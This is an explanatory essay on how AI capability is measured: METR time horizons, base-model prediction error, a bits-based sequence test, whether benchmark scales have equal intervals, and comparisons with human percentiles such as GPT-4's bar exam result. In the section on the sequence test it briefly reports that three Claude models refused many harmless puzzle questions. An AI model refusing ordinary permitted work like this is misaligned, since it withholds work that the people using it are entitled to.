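An hour is a fixed unit, but the number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each project, like freelancers or recent hires, so someone who already knows the code would usually be faster. METR therefore thinks it probably overestimates how long the tasks would take professionals in their own jobs, and so overestimates the horizons too.

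Witkin's main complaint about METR's timing, in *Against the METR graph*, is that it relies on a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than intended by as much as individuals typically differ. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and in the same analysis, accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

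Growth estimates are much more robust. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10%. This makes sense, because if everyone had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would double, and GPT-5's would still be about 60 times GPT-4's.

The ratio would change if the error varied with task length. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and growth at the top of the scale would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. One reason to suspect such an error is that METR's contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

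The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call GPT-4's four-minute horizon "completely arbitrary". They argue that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4 reached 50% success at 30 seconds of human time, and another on which it reached 50% at 20 minutes. Counting the words in a long passage, for instance, takes a person a long time but has been trivial for ordinary software for decades.

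This objection is right about the length of the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so "a horizon of 12 hours" always means 12 hours on METR's kind of task. Marcus and Davis go further and conclude that the graph is useless for prediction, which is harder to accept if the trend looks similar across several domains.

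METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system achieves more improvement for the money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. The measure counts partial improvements and includes the cost of computing as well as labour. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the estimate comes from a single contest.

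### Error in predicting text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful product, for example by rewarding the model for solving problems correctly.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their base models by prediction error and use the results to inform shared safety standards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses the proposal at length in the newsletter thezvi.

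To measure the error, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the average error is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

This is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^L. Lower values are better for both.

Suppose two models predict the same four tokens. Model A gives them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, for a log-perplexity of 1.15 and a perplexity of 3.2. Model B gives them 50%, 50%, 80% and 20%, for a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. On average, B is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

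OpenAI published log-perplexities for its base models. Log-perplexity changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It then began to fall with GPT-5.3, dropped steeply by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for OpenAI's next internal model.

Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

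These are small changes in the error itself. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 means the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 47% to 50%. The formula doesn't explain why this should matter so much for mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account but points out that almost everything about AI models has been improving at once, so the lower error may not have caused the breakthrough. Results from one model are also too little evidence for a threshold.

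Prediction error has advantages as a measure of progress. Nobody has to write difficult tasks or hire experts to do them, and it can keep falling after a model gets every question right on an ordinary test. It reflects better training methods as well as larger computing budgets. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it a better basis than computing power alone for agreements on the pace of development.

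Log-perplexity is difficult to compare between developers because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities, or average errors per token, are 0.8 and 1.0. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer.

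OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published series may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means longer tokens, so the change could account for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 and hide a real improvement.

Developers can avoid this problem by using bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure for future comparisons. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's directly, because the models use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same text. MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

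The choice of text matters as much as the tokenizer. The text must be new to every model, since a model that has seen a passage in training may predict it from memory. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out collection is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out. If several developers published results on a larger text that none of them had trained on, we could check whether the recent drop is real.

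Even a perfect measurement would cover only the base model. Mowshowitz concludes from the flat stretch that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer. A measure that misses most of that progress can't be the only measure of capability, although it may still be useful for tracking pretraining.

### A test measured in bits

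*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes C-test ONE, a test whose questions have a known difficulty before any person or model has solved them. Each question shows the beginning of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One example begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and lists Mediterranean countries clockwise.

The definition of difficulty comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine a computer that looks for the rule behind a sequence by trying out all possible programs, giving more time to the shorter ones. It will find a program of ℓ bits that runs for τ steps after at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is Levin's measure of complexity:

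Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ

A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has a Kt of 20 bits, which corresponds to a search of about a million steps, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

Hernández-Orallo's original C-test, from 1998, used a very simple computer with no knowledge of the world, so even a list of English kings would need a long program. The new test replaces that computer with a small language model, called the reference machine, whose "programs" are hints in plain English, such as "chemical elements".

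The size of a hint, in bits, depends on the probability the reference machine assigns to it after reading the visible part of the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits. The difficulty of the question is the size of the smallest hint that leads the reference machine to the right answer, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens it processes on the way. If the machine can continue the sequence without help, the hint adds 0 bits.

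A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the questions by starting from a rule, so the answer is known even when the question is too hard for any current model. Each question then has to pass three checks:

- **Validity.** Gemini must produce the same sequence when it runs the rule several times.
- **Unquestionability.** There must be no rival rule of similar cost that fits the visible terms but continues differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check. The next letter is c if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, and d if every letter after a appears twice.
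- **Certification.** The reference machine must reach the right continuation with the help of some hint.

Of 151 questions, 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 passed all three checks.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models. Success fell as the calculated difficulty in bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. But the number of bits for the hint alone predicted success almost as well (−0.78), and the number for the visible terms reached −0.68. These results give little reason to prefer Levin's formula to simpler measures.

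A model's ability, in bits, is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Ability in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with ECI score across the ten models that have both. This is encouraging, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94.

Hernández-Orallo claims that the scale is a ratio scale because it has a true zero. Neither the ECI nor log-perplexity is a ratio scale when used to measure capability. Zero bits would mean that a question needs no hint and almost no computation. But the zero in the fitted curves is partly an assumption, because Hernández-Orallo added artificial data points with 100% success at zero difficulty.

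The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, and with Phi-4, from another developer. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which a model's predicted success falls to one third.

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 283 | 178 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 244 | 162 |
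| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 168 | 235 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 238 | 174 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 123 | 186 | 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 160 | 125 |
| *Hardest certified question* | 380 | 190 | 187 |

If the scale had a stable zero, changing the reference machine might change the size of the unit but not the ratio between two models. But GPT-5.6 Sol's value is 2.0 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when the reference machine is Qwen3-14B, 1.8 times when it is Qwen3-8B and 1.4 times when it is Phi-4. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since each machine certified a different, fairly small set of questions.

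Whether a newer model does better or worse can even depend on which other model is used to measure it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improves on its predecessor, 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 29 bits with Qwen3-14B and 26 bits with Qwen3-8B, but does 10 bits worse with Phi-4.

Other features of the test complicate comparisons. Three Claude models, including Fable 5.1, refused so many questions that Hernández-Orallo ran them with a fallback. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the questions and took the test, which may have helped it. All the questions are in English, draw mainly on Western culture and involve only sequences.

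The test's main strength is its range. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the hardest certified question is at 380 bits, while Sol's success rate falls to one third at 190 bits. Few questions are in that upper range, but a 14-billion-parameter model was enough to certify them. Evaluators could therefore prepare a test for a much stronger generation before it exists, which METR can't do without finding people to time or guessing how long they would take.

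### Measuring a new generation on each scale

How much OpenAI's models appear to have improved depends heavily on the unit. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, METR's estimate of their time horizon grew about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to about six hours, while prediction error hardly changed. Both results can be correct, because METR tests the finished model with its tools and OpenAI's prediction-error series covers only the base model.

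Developers can measure prediction error as soon as pretraining ends, earlier than the other two measurements and before anyone knows how the finished model will perform. A large drop is therefore a reason to expect a stronger generation. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for this number because they can't run a private base model.

The time horizon is the easiest of these scales to relate to work. If a new model's horizon rises from two hours to four, a software team can infer that it will probably complete more of the longer, well-defined tasks they would give to a freelancer. That inference doesn't extend to tasks that need knowledge of the project or judgement about what to build. The estimate also takes METR at least one or two weeks per model, and it depends on guesses for tasks longer than those METR has timed humans doing.

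A gain on C-test ONE has no comparable interpretation yet. Taken literally, the 25-bit gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 with Qwen3-14B corresponds to a 34-million-fold difference in search for an idealised program that tries one hint after another. Nobody has shown how that difference translates into better code or research. Until someone does, the test is better suited to checking whether a new model can solve questions its predecessor could not than to estimating how much more useful the new model is.

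## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains

A claim that AI improved twice as fast this year as last year needs an interval scale. Test results show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but researchers disagree about whether the results can show how much better.

### One trend on three scales

Ho and colleagues published a formula for converting the capability scores in their index into METR's time horizons:

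time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on their original scale, and the horizon is in minutes. They also estimated that frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, whatever the starting value of C. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months.

The table shows a hypothetical series of models that starts at GPT-4's level and gains exactly 0.55 units a year. The last two columns give the index formula's predicted scores on WinoGrande, the commonsense test that anchors the original scale.

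| Year | Capability | Gain | Time horizon | Gain | WinoGrande | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – | 83.2% | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes | 89.6% | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 93.7% | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours | 96.3% | 2.6 points |

All three scales rank the same four models in the same order. Progress is steady when measured in units of capability. It accelerates when measured in hours, with the third year contributing 87% of the three-year gain, and slows down on WinoGrande, where the third year contributes only 20%.

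The conversion formula is a line fitted to scattered points, so it can be very inaccurate for a single model. But the three trends would still conflict even if the formula were exact.

### Lewis's argument

In *General capability* (2026), which he wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. He starts from the gap between what a test measures and what we want to know. A score on a maths test measures how well someone answers that kind of question, which in turn is related to how good they are at maths. Even if both links are loose, a higher score is evidence of greater ability, but comparing the sizes of gains requires both links to be almost exact.

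Equal steps on a scale are sometimes equal gains. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not necessarily 10% better at football.

The next premise concerns the link function, the curve that converts capability into a predicted score. On the ECI's logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts about as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis points out that this equality comes from the curve rather than from the scores themselves.

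A different curve gives different intervals. On Ho and colleagues' alternative, a cut-off straight line, the rise from 88% to 95% is less than a third as large as the rise from 27% to 50%. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, so there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

In principle, better data could settle which curve to use. Chess ratings switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But such curves differ mainly at very high and very low scores, where AI benchmark results are noisy.

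Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because any reasonable curve would give broadly the same picture. To show this, Lewis replaced every model's ECI value with its rank. The ranks correlated with the original values at about 0.97, and the graph of progress looked much the same.

A graph that looks similar with ranks on the vertical axis shows that the overall rise is robust, but it can't show much about the pace of improvement or the size of each gain. Ranks are a poor measure of pace because they depend on how often companies release models. The top rank rises by one if a developer releases one much stronger model, but by a hundred if it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps.

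### Why a shared curve matters

Lewis's main objection is that the ECI assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Epoch AI lets the curve shift and stretch between benchmarks, but there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all follow a logistic curve. Benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard questions, for example, do not follow one.

Suppose we drop this assumption and require only that scores rise with capability. The intervals then disappear, for the following reason:

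1. Start with capabilities C and a curve f for each benchmark that together reproduce every score, so that score = f(C).
2. Choose any increasing function g, and give each model a new capability, C′ = g(C).
3. Redraw each benchmark's curve as f′(x) = f(g⁻¹(x)), which reverses the change before converting capability into a score.
4. The predicted scores are now f′(C′) = f(C), exactly as before.

Since both versions predict the same scores, we can't tell them apart with any amount of benchmark data. If g is the conversion formula above, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in the first version becomes a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the second. We therefore know the order of the models but nothing about the distances between them, which statisticians describe as knowing capability only up to an increasing (or monotonic) transformation.

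The argument is valid, but it shows only that the ECI's intervals depend on the shared curve, not that the shared curve is wrong. If the true curves were all close to logistic, a badly warped scale would make most of them visibly lopsided, and researchers could look for this. With a few dozen benchmarks and most scores missing, they could probably detect a severe distortion but not a moderate one, which would still be enough to change a growth rate.

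### What happened when schools measured growth

Education researchers have the same problem when they measure how much pupils learn from one grade to the next. Pupils in grades 3 and 4, for example, take different tests, so researchers place the tests for several grades on one scale, called a vertical scale, often by giving neighboring grades some of the same questions.

*Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) illustrates the difficulty with height. It converts the heights of 160 boys from centimetres into age equivalents, the age at which each height is typical. The boys grew by an average of 7.4 cm between the ages of 13 and 14, and by 1.0 cm between 17 and 18. In age equivalents, both gains are about one year by definition, so the teenage growth spurt doesn't show up.

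Whether the boys became more alike also depends on the scale. Between ages 14 and 18, the standard deviation of their heights fell from 7.9 to 6.5 cm as late developers caught up. In age equivalents it rose from 1.8 to 3.9 years, because an extra centimetre represents many more "years" once growth has nearly stopped.

We can check that each centimetre is the same length by laying rulers end to end, but we can't check the units of a school test this way. Schulz and Nicewander simulated pupils whose spread in achievement stayed constant from grade 1 to grade 12 on an item response theory (IRT) scale. When the same pupils' achievement was expressed in grade equivalents, which are commonly reported to American parents, the spread roughly tripled. A researcher asking whether the gap between strong and weak pupils grows would therefore conclude that it doesn't on the IRT scale and that it does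 in grade equivalents.

Schulz argues that a scale is unsuitable for studying growth if it fixes the shape of growth in advance, as grade equivalents do by making the typical pupil gain one unit every year. The ECI doesn't do this, because Epoch AI fits it without using release dates. The logistic curve influences the shape of the trend, but the scores could still have produced a plateau or a sudden jump.

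*A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the vertical scales of 16 American states. On average, reading scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4, but by only 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. Growth in mathematics slowed similarly. The states varied widely, however, with reading growth between grades 7 and 8 ranging from zero to 0.66 standard deviations.

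Some of this variation may be real, since states differ in what they teach and test. But in two states, pupils in a higher grade scored below those in the grade beneath on the original scale. Officials and their testing contractors then adjusted the higher grade's scores to fit a smooth trend. Dadey and Briggs note that if such adjustments are acceptable, a state could produce any pattern of growth it wanted.

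Suppose a reading programme raises grade 8 scores by 0.20 standard deviations. That is more than a year's normal progress in Arizona, where pupils gained 0.13 that year, but about a third of a year's in New Mexico, where they gained 0.59. A claim that a new AI model represents "a year of progress" has the same weakness if the size of a year's progress depends on the scale.

*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (Briggs and Weeks, 2009) built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests, to separate the effect of the method from real differences between pupils. The scales differed in their IRT model, their method of linking the grades and their method of estimating ability. These choices changed how much growth the scales showed, but growth slowed from grade to grade on all eight. So a qualitative pattern can hold across a range of reasonable choices. All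 eight scales used IRT, though, and grade equivalents would have shown no slowdown.

The choice of shared questions also affects how large a gain appears. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* reports that pupils in grades 3 to 7 appeared to gain much more in mathematics when the shared questions came from the higher grade than when they came from the lower one. This is probably because the older pupils had studied the harder material and the younger ones had not.

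### The Rasch model and its price

Some psychometricians think that a stricter form of IRT, the Rasch model, does provide an interval scale. It requires every question to have the same slope:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(Y − X))

X is the test-taker's ability and Y is the question's difficulty. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, hard or easy, so the unit always has the same meaning.

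A point on the ECI does not correspond to a fixed change in a model's odds of success, because the index's benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point gain multiplies those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Evaluators could build a Rasch scale for AI by keeping only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. But they would lose much of their data, and a good fit would prove little if they had chosen the benchmarks for fitting well. Lewis adds that the scale's equal steps would be in the log-odds of a correct answer. The relationship between those log-odds and ability at mathematics or programming would still be unknown.

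The choice of log-odds is a convention. If we write A for e^X and B for e^Y, the same model becomes P(correct) = A/(A + B) and makes identical predictions. But when X rises steadily, A rises exponentially. Schulz and Nicewander cite the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who showed more generally in 1980 that researchers can rescale ability without making the model fit any worse, although growth then looks quite different.

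They still defend log-odds as a practical choice. If the questions represent skills that matter, the odds of answering them correctly may be what a school wants to know. An AI developer might reasonably take the same view of a benchmark built from its own customers' tasks.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects to the whole approach, arguing that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities with equal units when they ought to test this. Michell imagines perfect questions, where everyone above a certain ability succeeds and everyone below it fails. A person who passes ten such questions is more able than one who passes nine, but the answers don't show how far apart the two are. It is strange for an interval scale to disappear as the questions become more precise.

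Lewis suggests one could reply that a smooth curve gives more information than a sharp threshold, provided the smoothness reflects how ability works and isn't just noise. This reply is hard to apply to the ECI, because a benchmark's slope there depends partly on how wide a range of difficulty its designers chose.

The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, which had about 300 problems, to illustrate how such decisions affect scores. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved about 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that many similar problems required. The score would be the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the problems to tell which happened.

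### The case for reading the scales linearly

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other quantities need not be linear in the ECI, and that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. On this reading, the ECI can rise in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, and a change in the ECI's slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

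In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a contributor gives one reason to prefer this scale for studying the pace of progress. To raise its ECI, a model has to improve on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, whereas METR's results come mainly from longer coding tasks. This is a good argument that the ECI is broader, but it gives little reason to think that its units are equal.

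The word "impressive" suggests checking the scale against people's impressions. On the original scale, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that several strong models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel more gradual, and that their estimates for older models are unreliable. Lewis says the intervals were never meant to match anyone's impressions. The check is too weak to decide between these explanations, but it doesn't support the view that equal steps are equal gains.

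Agreement between different measures is better evidence that their intervals aren't arbitrary. The index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely fit a straight line, which would be surprising if both scales had arbitrary intervals, especially since METR bases task difficulty on how long people take. Lewis finds a similar relationship within METR's tests, where each extra 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

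However, both methods use a logistic curve, so they could share a distortion. If the capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, then the horizon rises exponentially with the score. We can use the agreement to convert one scale into the other, but not to determine which of them, if either, is proportional to capability.

Another response is to use a scale whose unit has a meaning of its own. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measurements such as time horizons and the profits earned by AI agents than of the share of tasks completed on a mixed benchmark. An hour is a constant unit, but doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubling its capability.

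Lewis tests that idea on two successive models. In the data Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but when any quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

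Lewis proposes that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard the task is for them. An adult answers a times-table question in a second or two, while a child who hasn't memorised the table takes much longer. The same adult might need weeks of study to solve an exam problem that a mathematics PhD student finishes in an afternoon. Research on human response times finds broadly this multiplicative pattern. If Lewis is right, each doubling of the horizon represents a roughly constant step in ability, and the exponential trend reflects how human working time grows with difficulty as much as it reflects AI progress.

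Lewis acknowledges that the data fit either interpretation. For a company that pays for labour by the hour, completing an eight-hour task may be worth twice as much as completing a four-hour one. Hours would then be the right scale for the value of the work, whether or not they also measure ability.

There is a middle ground between perfect intervals and a bare ranking, because people can often compare large gaps without having a unit. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. We can use such judgements to rule out absurd scales, but not to determine whether progress was 20% faster this year than last year.

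A better theory might eventually provide a unit. Early thermometers had a comparable problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so their scales disagreed. Scientists slowly resolved this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. They could use fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, but AI researchers have few equivalents.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

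A practical way to handle the uncertainty is to ask whether a claim would still be true after any increasing transformation of the scale.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Yes | The order stays the same |
| A model has passed a fixed threshold | Yes | The threshold moves with the models |
| An open model has reached the level the frontier had nine months ago | Yes | It needs only two equal levels and a calendar |
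| A level that cost $10 last year now costs $1 | Yes | It needs only equal levels and prices |
| Capability is rising by 15 points a year | No | The size of a point can vary along the scale |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | No | It compares two distances |
| One jump was bigger than another | No | It compares two distances |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | No | It also needs a true zero |

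Poor tests or noisy scores can make the first four claims wrong, but a change of scale cannot.

Estimates of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability often depend on the distances between scores. Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, but they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, and the relationship would be curved on a different capability scale. They also grouped models of similar capability and checked how much less computing power the later ones used. This more direct method depends much less on the scale, but few models were similar enough to compare, and the estimates ranged from a twofold to a 400-fold reduction a year.

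Claims about acceleration are the most sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose capability grows by 0.55 units in one year and twice that, 1.10 units, in the next. When capability is converted into time horizons with Ho and colleagues' formula, the second year's gain is about 65 times the first year's. If capability had grown by 0.55 units in both years, the second year's gain in time horizon would still have been 7.6 times the first year's.

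A sudden change in pace is easier to recognise than a gradual one. If the growth rate suddenly doubles, it doubles at the same moment on every smoothly transformed scale, because the transformation stretches progress just before and just after the change by the same factor. The exception is a scale that itself bends at that level, for instance where one set of tests takes over from another. Lewis suspects that such a bend may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

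## Scoring models against people

Most readers can't tell from an ECI of 161 whether a model is better than a person at the same tasks, so evaluators give people the same test and see where the model's score falls among theirs. The resulting percentile depends on which people take the test, but stretching the scale doesn't change it because it is based only on the order of the scores.

### From a score to a percentile

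Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe a procedure they developed at Google DeepMind. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and place an AI system separately on each:

1. Choose the reference population. They propose adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree.
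2. Test a large, demographically representative sample of these people, with the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system.
3. Calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

A model that beats 640 of 1,000 people is at the 64th percentile. "Human level" often means the 50th percentile, the level of the median person. Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have a significant weakness if it scores below the median on even one faculty, however good its average.

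Small samples give very rough percentiles. If a model beats 18 people out of 20, the best estimate is the 90th percentile, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the 68th to the 99th.

Other researchers have chosen different people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares models with a well-educated adult and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These are shares of a fixed standard, so they don't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of educated adults. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people recruited online on interactive grid puzzles. Their scores varied widely, often because some made little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score from the 20 attempts at each problem as the "human" score. It is meant to represent an average person who is paying attention. But the good attempts come from different people on different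 problems, so most participants would probably score lower on the whole test.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, in which multiple-choice questions and essays each count for half the points.

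The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated GPT-4's. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source for the figure in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. According to a footnote in the draft, GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. That description matches the chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

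Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. The median February score was about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with the scores of other groups.

| Reference population | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
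| July takers | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The organisers don't publish the spread of first-timers' scores either. Martínez assumed a normal distribution with the official mean of 287.6, and estimated its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On this curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beats 31 of every 69 people who pass, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

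The choice of reference population affects a model's measured improvement as well as its percentile. GPT-4 scores 88 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 when both are compared with February takers, but only 45 points higher when they are compared with people who passed, even though the models' answers are the same in both comparisons.

The score itself is also uncertain. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, the model got 75.6% of the questions right, close to the original 75.7%. But a bare prompt lowered this to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Among first-time takers, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

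The essay score is harder to defend. The original researchers graded the essays without the official rubric or the training that bar graders receive, and at first without blinding. They compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers from Maryland, but the scores of those sample answers are unknown.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. The objection to the February chart is still strong, because a group made up mostly of people who recently failed the exam is a poor basis for "top 10% of test takers". No single comparison group is right for every purpose. A law school might compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, and a law firm with people who passed. The firm would probably care most about the essays, where GPT-4's percentile is lowest and least reliable.

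### Humans at zero

An older convention replaces the whole range of human scores with a single number. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* rescales each result X on a benchmark as

(X − H)/|S − H|

where H is the human score and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The first system therefore starts at −1 and humans are at 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies the values by 100, so that systems start at −100. Its chart covers 1998 to 2023 and puts tests of handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and programming on the same axes.

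On each benchmark, the formula only shifts and stretches the raw score, so floor effects and saturation remain. Across benchmarks, it makes gaps of very different sizes look the same. Suppose humans score 90% on two tests, and the first system scores 88% on one and 20% on the other. One extra percentage point then raises a model's scaled score by 50 units on the first test and by 1.4 on the second. A steep line may only mean that the benchmark's first system was already close to the human score.

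The zero line also doesn't show which people set the human score. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 34.5% for online crowd workers and 89.8% for experts, the latter an estimate by the benchmark's creators. For GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it lists expert scores of 81.2% from the benchmark's creators and 69.7% from experts recruited by OpenAI. If the first system scored 40%, a model that scores 75% would be at −15 with the higher expert score and +18 with the lower one. Whether the model has overtaken experts therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

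### The world population as a reference

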